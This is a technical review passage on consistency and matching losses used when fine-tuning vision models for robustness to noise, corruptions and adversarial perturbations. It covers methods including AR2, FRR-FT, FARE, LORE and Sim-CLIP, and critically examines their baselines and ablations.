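Two methods from 2026 add matching losses to networks with pretrained weights. Khazem (2026), in *Margin and Consistency Supervision for Calibrated and Robust Vision Models*, matches clean outputs to outputs under blur and Gaussian noise at a level of 0.1. Khazem's loss has three parts, with a weight of 0.5 on the KL divergence and 0.1 on a margin penalty:

$$L = H(y, p) + 0.5\, \mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q) + 0.1 \max(0,\, 1 - \gamma)^2$$

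The margin $\gamma$ is the gap between the logit of the correct class and the highest other logit. The penalty pushes this gap up to at least 1, so a small change in the logits is less likely to change the prediction.

Clean accuracy rose in most tests. ResNet-50 improved from 87.6% to 91.1% on CIFAR-10 and from 63.4% to 69.2% on CIFAR-100. But these baselines were weak. The smaller ResNet-18 of Tsiligkaridis and Tsiligkaridis reached 75.8% on CIFAR-100 with ordinary training. A network that generalizes as poorly as the ResNet-50 baselines has more to gain from almost any regularization.

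The matching loss by itself had a much smaller effect. Khazem tested the parts separately on CIFAR-100 with ConvNeXt-Tiny, a modern convolutional network. Clean accuracy was 75.5% with ordinary training, 75.9% with the margin penalty, 76.2% with the matching loss and 77.7% with both. The 0.7-point gain from matching is no larger than the typical variation between runs in Khazem's main CIFAR-100 experiments. Khazem also did not train a network on the noisy and blurred images with their true labels, so the gain could come from the additional images.

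The method was least successful on MobileNetV3-Small, the smallest network in the study, where a method that blends pairs of images often did better. Khazem suggests that the network lacks the capacity to learn both stable predictions and wide margins. This may again be underfitting, but there is no training loss to test that explanation.

The second method uses no clean images. In *ByteAction*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained a network to recognize human actions from the raw bytes of JPEG files, because even light damage usually prevents a program from decoding the picture. They made two damaged copies of each training file by changing or deleting random bytes, on average about 2% of them in the weakly damaged copy and 14% in the strongly damaged one. The network learns to predict the true label from both copies, and a symmetrized KL divergence penalizes differences between its two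 outputs.

Weak damage can leave little of the information missing, so the weak copy partly plays the role of the clean image. Accuracy on intact files changed little, while accuracy averaged over 12 kinds and strengths of damage rose sharply:

| Dataset | Intact, before | Intact, after | Damaged, before | Damaged, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford40 | 61.3% | 62.0% | 24.4% | 44.6% |
| PPMI | 50.1% | 49.8% | 16.4% | 31.3% |
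| VOC2012 Action | 59.1% | 60.5% | 28.7% | 47.2% |

The baseline network was never trained on damaged files. The new network was trained on damaged files with true labels, with whole regions of bytes erased as further augmentation and a matching loss on its outputs. The ablation tests the erasing separately but adds the damaged files and the matching loss together, so training on damaged files could explain most or all of the gain.

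### Matching attention maps

Zhang, Wang and Zhao (2025), in *AR2*, match where a network finds evidence for each class. Like the feature-map loss of Kapoor and colleagues, their loss compares values inside the network, but it uses only the last convolutional layer. If $f_k(x)$ is feature map $k$ in that layer and $w_{ck}$ is the weight connecting it to class $c$, the class activation map is

$$M_c(x) = \sum_k w_{ck}\, f_k(x)$$

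High values mark the parts of the image that count in favour of class $c$. In a ResNet, the average of the map over all positions is the logit for that class, apart from a constant. Matching the maps therefore matches the logits and also requires the evidence to come from the same parts of the image.

AR2 starts with a trained network and keeps a frozen copy of it. It compares the maps of both the clean and the corrupted image with the frozen copy's map for the clean image:

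$$L = \sum_c \Bigl[\mathrm{MSE}\bigl(M_c(x), M_c^{\mathrm{ref}}(x)\bigr) + \alpha\, \mathrm{MSE}\bigl(M_c(x'), M_c^{\mathrm{ref}}(x)\bigr)\Bigr]$$

Here MSE is the mean squared difference and $M_c^{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the frozen copy's map. The sum covers only the few classes the network ranks highest for either image. The first term discourages the network from changing how it handles clean images, which should limit forgetting. Matching the clean and corrupted maps to each other, without the frozen copy, made the network less robust. Training alternates between this loss and ordinary fine-tuning with labels on clean and corrupted images.

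On ImageNet, with $\alpha$ at 0.8, AR2 raised average clean error slightly, from 23.9% for the original ResNet-50 to about 24.2%. AugMix lowered clean error to 22.4%, which accounts for most of the nearly two-point gap between the methods. With $\alpha$ at 1, AR2 reduced average clean error from 8.6% to 6.5% on CIFAR-10 and from 27.4% to 26.6% on CIFAR-100.

Comparing AR2's mCE of 54.0 on ImageNet-C with AugMix's 64.1 (lower is better) is unfair, because the AR2 score combines 15 separate networks, each trained on the corruption it is tested on. AugMix uses one network, trained without any of the 15 corruptions.

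As a control, Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned the CIFAR networks with labels alone, without the matching loss. The control's clean error was 9.2% on CIFAR-10 and 31.7% on CIFAR-100, higher than before fine-tuning. Even the worst AR2 networks had lower clean error, at 7.5% and 27.4%. The difference was larger on corrupted images, with an mCE on CIFAR-10 of 82.0 for the control and 30.4 for AR2.

The control did suspiciously badly, so this evidence for matching may be weaker than it appears. Fine-tuning with labels on Gaussian noise reduced errors on that noise by only about a tenth, whereas AR2 reduced them by four fifths. In the experiments of Tsiligkaridis and Tsiligkaridis, training on labelled noisy images alone raised accuracy on noisy CIFAR-10 images from 60% to 90%. The control may have trained too little. On CIFAR, AR2 alternates one matching step with one fine-tuning step, so a control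 that just omitted the matching steps would have received half as many updates.

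## Fine-tuning large pretrained vision models

A large pretrained model such as CLIP can already recognize many kinds of image, so the main danger in fine-tuning it is forgetting. CLIP compares an image's embedding with the embeddings of short captions, such as "a photo of a fox", and picks the class whose caption embedding is closest in direction. The class names can be anything, so the same model can classify cars, flowers or satellite photographs without training on them. This is called zero-shot classification, and fine-tuning on one dataset can make it less accurate on all the others.

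Fine-tuning can damage a pretrained model even without noise. In *Feed Two Birds with One Scone*, Yuan, Meng and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned CLIP on clean, labeled ImageNet images. With ViT-B/32, a vision transformer with image patches 32 pixels wide, accuracy rose from 63.3% to 76.2% on ImageNet and from 56.0% to 64.5% on a newly collected set of similar photographs. But it fell from 69.4% to 57.2% on paintings, sculptures and other renditions of ImageNet classes. The model had clearly learned ImageNet, so the drop on renditions is forgetting rather than underfitting.

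### Moving and frozen targets

The stability loss compares the noisy output with the clean output of the same network, which changes throughout training. Another option is to match a frozen copy of the original model, as AR2 does with activation maps. If $p_\theta$ is the output with the current weights and $p_0$ the output of the frozen copy, the two losses are

$$L_{\text{moving}} = H(y, p_\theta(x)) + \alpha\, D(p_\theta(x), p_\theta(x'))$$

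$$L_{\text{frozen}} = H(y, p_\theta(x)) + \alpha\, D(p_0(x), p_\theta(x'))$$

Stop-gradient does not freeze the target in this sense, because the next step computes a new one with the updated weights.

The moving-target and frozen-target losses are equal at the start of fine-tuning, when the model and its frozen copy are identical, but they can differ as the model changes. Suppose the original model gave a clean image the output (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), and the fine-tuned model now gives (0.4, 0.4, 0.2) for both the clean image and its noisy copy. With a moving target, the KL divergence is zero because the current clean and noisy outputs match. With a frozen target, it is 0.18, and its gradient pulls the noisy output back towards the original prediction. The moving-target loss therefore doesn't penalize forgetting that affects clean and noisy images equally.

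A frozen target also prevents the model from minimizing the matching loss by giving every input the same output, as it can with a moving target, unless the original model's outputs were constant too. But a frozen target preserves the original model's mistakes throughout training, whereas a moving target improves once the clean loss has corrected the clean prediction.

### Combining both targets

Yuan and colleagues' method, FRR-FT, uses both kinds of target. For an altered copy $x'$ of each image, its loss is

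$$L = H(y, f_\theta(x)) + \lambda_1 \left\| f_\theta(x') - f_0(x') \right\|^2 + \lambda_2\, \mathrm{KL}(f_\theta(x) \,\|\, f_\theta(x'))$$

where $f_\theta$ is the output of the model in training and $f_0$ that of the frozen original. The copies come from RandAugment, which applies randomly chosen image operations, so the last term is the KL stability loss with these operations in place of Gaussian noise. The middle term differs slightly from the frozen loss above, because it compares the two models on the same altered image. It holds the fine-tuned model to whatever the original predicted for that image, right or wrong, and doesn't by itself require clean and altered outputs to match.

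Yuan and colleagues fine-tuned four versions of CLIP on ImageNet for ten epochs. They tested each version on ImageNet and on four shifted test sets: the new photographs, the renditions, hand-drawn sketches, and photographs chosen because they mislead classifiers.

| CLIP model | ImageNet, pretrained | ImageNet, ordinary fine-tuning | ImageNet, FRR-FT | Shifted sets, pretrained | Shifted sets, ordinary fine-tuning | Shifted sets, FRR-FT |
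|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 59.8% | 76.2% | 76.9% | 43.6% | 41.6% | 46.3% |
| ViT-B/32 | 63.3% | 76.2% | 79.0% | 49.8% | 45.4% | 52.2% |
| ViT-B/16 | 68.3% | 81.3% | 83.3% | 59.4% | 54.1% | 63.0% |
| ViT-L/14 | 75.6% | 85.3% | 86.8% | 72.0% | 67.4% | 74.3% |

In all four cases, FRR-FT beat ordinary fine-tuning on ImageNet and beat the pretrained model's average accuracy on the shifted sets. Some forgetting remained, however. With ViT-B/32, accuracy on the renditions and the misleading photographs was still about three points below the pretrained model's, but large gains on the new photographs and sketches offset these losses in the average.

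The ablation on ViT-B/32 shows how much the stability term does without the frozen model:

| Fine-tuning loss | ImageNet | Shifted sets |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 63.3% | 49.8% |
| Labels only | 76.2% | 45.4% |
| Labels and stability term | 78.6% | 48.5% |
| Labels and both terms | 78.8% | 52.2% |

The stability term recovered 3.1 of the 4.4 points that ordinary fine-tuning had lost on the shifted sets. Yuan and colleagues report that the frozen term alone recovered all of them and also raised ImageNet accuracy, but they give no exact figures for it. The moving target therefore reduced forgetting, but less than the frozen one did.

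Part of each gain may come from RandAugment itself. Yuan and colleagues don't report a model fine-tuned on the same altered images with their true labels but without matching, the control Botev and colleagues used to isolate the effect of a matching loss.

Results on other datasets suggest that FRR-FT does more than preserve the original outputs. On iWildCam, a collection of wildlife photographs from automatic cameras, the pretrained ViT-B/32 was right only 7.5% of the time at the training locations and 12.9% at new ones. Ordinary fine-tuning raised these to 64.2% and 60.2%, and FRR-FT to 79.9% and 72.5%. The pretrained model had few correct predictions to preserve, so most of FRR-FT's gain over ordinary fine-tuning probably came from the altered images, the stability term or general regularization. The gain also depended on the model and the data. With ViT-L/14 on iWildCam, it was only 1.2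 points at the training locations and 1.5 at new ones. With ViT-B/32 on a set of satellite images, it was 1.3 points on familiar regions and 1.8 on new countries and later dates.

### Matching attacked images to the original embeddings

FARE relies on a frozen target alone. Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Robust CLIP*, designed it to protect CLIP's image encoder against adversarial attacks. Like TRADES, it searches for the most damaging change to each image, but it uses no labels and no separate loss on clean images. With $\phi$ for the embedding and $\epsilon$ for the largest change allowed in any pixel value, the loss is

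$$L_{\text{FARE}}(x) = \max_{\|x' - x\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \left\| \phi_\theta(x') - \phi_0(x) \right\|^2$$

The allowed versions $x'$ include the original image, so a loss of zero would leave the embeddings of all clean training images unchanged.

Keeping an image's embedding close to its original position also preserves its similarity to every caption, including captions for classes missing from the fine-tuning data. Schlarmann and colleagues prove that if the embedding moves by a distance $d$, its cosine similarity to any caption changes by at most $2d / \|\phi_0(x)\|$. This bound is useful only when $d$ is small, and FARE keeps $d$ small only for images like those it trains on.

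They compared FARE with TeCoA, an earlier method by Mao and colleagues that trains on attacked ImageNet images with their true labels. Both methods fine-tuned the image encoder of CLIP's ViT-L/14 on ImageNet for two epochs, with the same training settings and pixel limits of 2 or 4 steps on the 0-to-255 scale. The attacks in the table can change each pixel by 2 steps:

| Fine-tuning | ImageNet, clean | ImageNet, attacked | 13 other datasets, clean | 13 other datasets, attacked |
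|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.9% | 0.0% | 73.1% | 0.0% |
| TeCoA, limit 2 | 80.2% | 62.3% | 60.0% | 43.6% |
| FARE, limit 2 | 74.2% | 46.1% | 67.0% | 43.1% |
| TeCoA, limit 4 | 75.2% | 60.6% | 54.2% | 42.3% |
| FARE, limit 4 | 70.4% | 52.4% | 61.1% | 45.9% |

TeCoA, which trains with labels, did better on ImageNet, but FARE kept about 7 points more clean accuracy on the other datasets. On attacked images from those datasets, TeCoA was half a point ahead at the smaller attack limit and FARE was 3.6 points ahead at the larger one. At the smaller limit, TeCoA raised clean ImageNet accuracy by 5.3 points, although it trained only on attacked images, and lowered clean accuracy on the other datasets by 13.1 points. FARE lost 0.7 points on clean ImageNet images and 6.1 on clean images from the other datasets. TeCoA's main drawback was forgetting, since its accuracy on the task it trained on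 went up.

TeCoA may still have underfitted ImageNet somewhat. Testing this requires a comparison with a model fine-tuned on clean images, not with the pretrained one. Yuan and colleagues reached 85.3% with ordinary fine-tuning of ViT-L/14, 5 points above TeCoA at the smaller limit and 10 points above it at the larger one. The gap is only a rough guide because they fine-tuned for ten epochs instead of two and also trained the classifier. Neither group reports clean training losses.

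TeCoA also moved the embeddings further from the originals than FARE did. On 500 clean ImageNet images, the average squared distance was 237 after TeCoA and 33 after FARE at the smaller limit. When Schlarmann and colleagues attacked the FARE model, changing each pixel by up to 4 steps, its distance rose to 104, still less than half of TeCoA's on clean images.

This drift also affects systems built on CLIP. LLaVA, which answers questions about pictures, passes CLIP's embeddings to a language model trained on the original ones. Its average score on four captioning and question-answering tasks was 76.2 with the original encoder. At the smaller limit, it was 71.1 with FARE and 61.6 with TeCoA.

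FARE did not preserve accuracy on every dataset. On EuroSAT, a set of satellite images, accuracy fell from 62.6% to 25.4%, slightly below TeCoA's 26.1%. The fine-tuning used only ImageNet photographs, so no training target kept the embeddings of satellite images close to their original values.

### Successors to FARE

A stronger attack pulls the model harder, and FARE has no separate term to keep clean embeddings in place. Khodabandeh, Afzali and colleagues (2025), in *LORE*, found that its clean accuracy drops sharply early in training when the pixel limit is large. Their method keeps the FARE loss and limits how far each clean embedding can move:

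$$\left\| \phi_\theta(x) - \phi_0(x) \right\|^2 \le \rho \left\| \phi_0(x) \right\|^2$$

With $\rho$ at 0.1, an embedding may move by up to 32% of its original length. A small additional network sets the penalty for each image and raises it where the embedding has moved too far. The mathematical guarantee is loose, since at this setting similarities to captions could still change by as much as 0.63, but the constraint helped in practice. The table shows average accuracy on the 13 other datasets for ViT-B/32, which scored 64.0% on clean images before fine-tuning. The attacks can change each pixel by one step:

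| Limit in training | FARE, clean | LORE, clean | FARE, attacked | LORE, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60.0% | 60.5% | 35.6% | 38.7% |
| 2 | 54.1% | 57.0% | 39.4% | 42.5% |
| 4 | 44.7% | 50.2% | 37.2% | 42.2% |

LORE's advantage at the largest limit may be partly due to a weak FARE baseline. Schlarmann and colleagues had trained FARE on the same architecture at the same limit and measured 48.6% on clean images, which would reduce the advantage from 5.5 points to 1.6. The advantage was much larger for DINOv2, whose smallest tested version kept 75.1% clean ImageNet accuracy with LORE and 55.1% with FARE at a limit of 8.

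Khodabandeh and colleagues also tested ViT-B/32 on ImageNet-C. FARE, trained with a perturbation limit of 2, lost considerable accuracy under common corruptions, while LORE stayed much more accurate and beat the original CLIP on JPEG compression. Training against worst-case changes therefore doesn't guarantee robustness to ordinary distortions, and can reduce it if the model forgets too much.

Not all successors use a frozen target. *Sim-CLIP* (Hossain and Imteaj, 2024) passes both the clean and attacked images through the encoder being trained and maximizes the cosine similarity between their embeddings. This loss doesn't depend on the original model, so the encoder could minimize it by giving every image the same embedding. To prevent this, *Sim-CLIP* applies stop-gradient to each embedding in turn and averages the two resulting losses.

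This moving target preserved clean performance at least as well as FARE. LLaVA scored 121.9 for captioning clean COCO photographs with the original encoder, 123.5 with FARE and 125.6 with Sim-CLIP, the latter two trained with pixel limits of 2. The two methods also measure distance differently, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the target. Both trained for only two epochs at a low learning rate, which probably kept the Sim-CLIP encoder close to the original without an explicit constraint.

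Hossain and Imteaj's scores under attack are hard to compare with earlier ones because their attacks were probably much weaker. They measured a score of 86.4 on COCO for LLaVA with FARE under attacks of up to 4 steps, whereas Schlarmann and colleagues measured 31.0.

In *Unifying Adversarially Robust Model Experts in Vision-Language Models*, Nguyen, Dong and colleagues (2026) train one encoder on labels with TeCoA and another to match a frozen target's embeddings with FARE. They add a loss that keeps the two encoders' outputs on clean images similar, and continually average their weights into a third encoder. They report that this merged encoder outperforms encoders trained with either method alone. They combine the methods because of the trade-off in the results above, where labels help most on the classes used in training and matching embeddings transfers better to new classes.

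### Noise robustness before fine-tuning

Pretrained models already differ greatly in how well they handle noise. Kim, Kawano and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking Noise-Resistant Vision*, tested 1,174 of them on ImageNet with Gaussian noise at levels between 0.2 and 0.44. The same ViT-B/16 architecture gave very different results depending on its pretraining:

| Pretraining of ViT-B/16 | Clean accuracy | Noisy accuracy |
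|---|---|---|
| ImageNet labels, AugReg recipe | 79.2% | 62.2% |
| ImageNet-21K labels, original recipe | 81.8% | 60.9% |
| ImageNet-21K labels, AugReg recipe | 84.5% | 71.2% |
| ImageNet-21K labels, later AugReg recipe | 85.1% | 74.5% |
| OpenAI's CLIP, fine-tuned on ImageNet | 85.3% | 67.1% |

ImageNet-21K is a larger version of ImageNet, and AugReg is a training recipe that tunes data augmentation and regularization. The last two models in the table have almost the same clean accuracy, but their accuracy on noisy images differs by more than 7 points. When fine-tuning methods are compared using different starting models, differences in the results can therefore be due more to the models than to the methods.

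Kim and colleagues recommend transformers with larger patches because these rose most in rank among all 1,174 models when noise was added. But rank can be misleading here, as larger patches went with larger losses among the ViT-B models pretrained on ImageNet-21K with the AugReg recipe. Noise lowered their scores by 12.3 points with patches 8 pixels wide, 13.3 with 16 and 15.4 with 32. The evidence on resolution is clearer. With the original recipe, ViT-B/16 scored 60.9% on noisy images at 224 pixels and 54.9% at 384, although the higher resolution was better on clean images.

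Input normalization matters too. Before an image enters the network, the program subtracts a fixed mean from each colour channel and divides by a fixed standard deviation. CLIP divides by about 0.27, while many transformers trained on labels divide by 0.5. If $L_z$ is the most that the network can amplify a change in its normalized input, noise $\eta$ can change the output by at most

$$\frac{L_z}{\sigma_{\min}} \|\eta\|$$

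where $\sigma_{\min}$ is the smallest of the three divisors. For the same $L_z$, CLIP's limit is 1.91 times as high.

Kim and colleagues fine-tuned six CLIP models on clean photographs of cats and dogs, normalizing the images once with CLIP's constants and once with a mean and divisor of 0.5. Using 0.5 raised accuracy on noisy test images by 6.5 to 21.6 points, while the change in clean accuracy ranged from −0.5 to +2.3 points. Fine-tuning included no noisy images, so the models became more robust to noise without training on it.

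The formula doesn't fully explain these gains. Dividing by a larger number shrinks the picture and the noise equally, so the ratio between them stays the same. The formula also gives only an upper limit, and fine-tuning can change how much the network amplifies its input. Normalization doesn't account for all of CLIP's weakness either. When all three models used constants of 0.5, OpenAI's CLIP scored 77.3% on noisy pet images, while two transformers pretrained on labels scored 89.2% and 92.6%.

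### Staying close to a good model

Training CLIP on labels improved its performance on the target task but damaged its performance on others. Keeping outputs or embeddings close to those of an already good model gave the strongest protection. The fine-tuning results therefore mostly support staying close to a good model, which is a different idea from the 2016 claim that matching clean predictions avoids underfitting. The main support for the 2016 claim is the stability term in FRR-FT, which reduced forgetting without a frozen copy of the model. But that term also raised ImageNet accuracy above that of ordinary fine-tuning on clean images, so its benefit isn't specific to underfitting caused by noise.

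Staying close to a good model may explain part of the 2016 results. Zheng and colleagues started from a trained network, updated only its last layers and used stability weights of 1 or less. The network's clean outputs probably changed little during training, so using them as a moving target would have been much like using a frozen one.

None of these CLIP experiments trained on Gaussian noise, so they don't test the 2016 claim directly. A direct test would fine-tune copies of the same pretrained model on images with Gaussian noise, using true labels, a moving target or a frozen target, and compare them with a copy fine-tuned only on clean images. Measuring each copy's training loss on clean images and its accuracy on other datasets would distinguish underfitting from forgetting.
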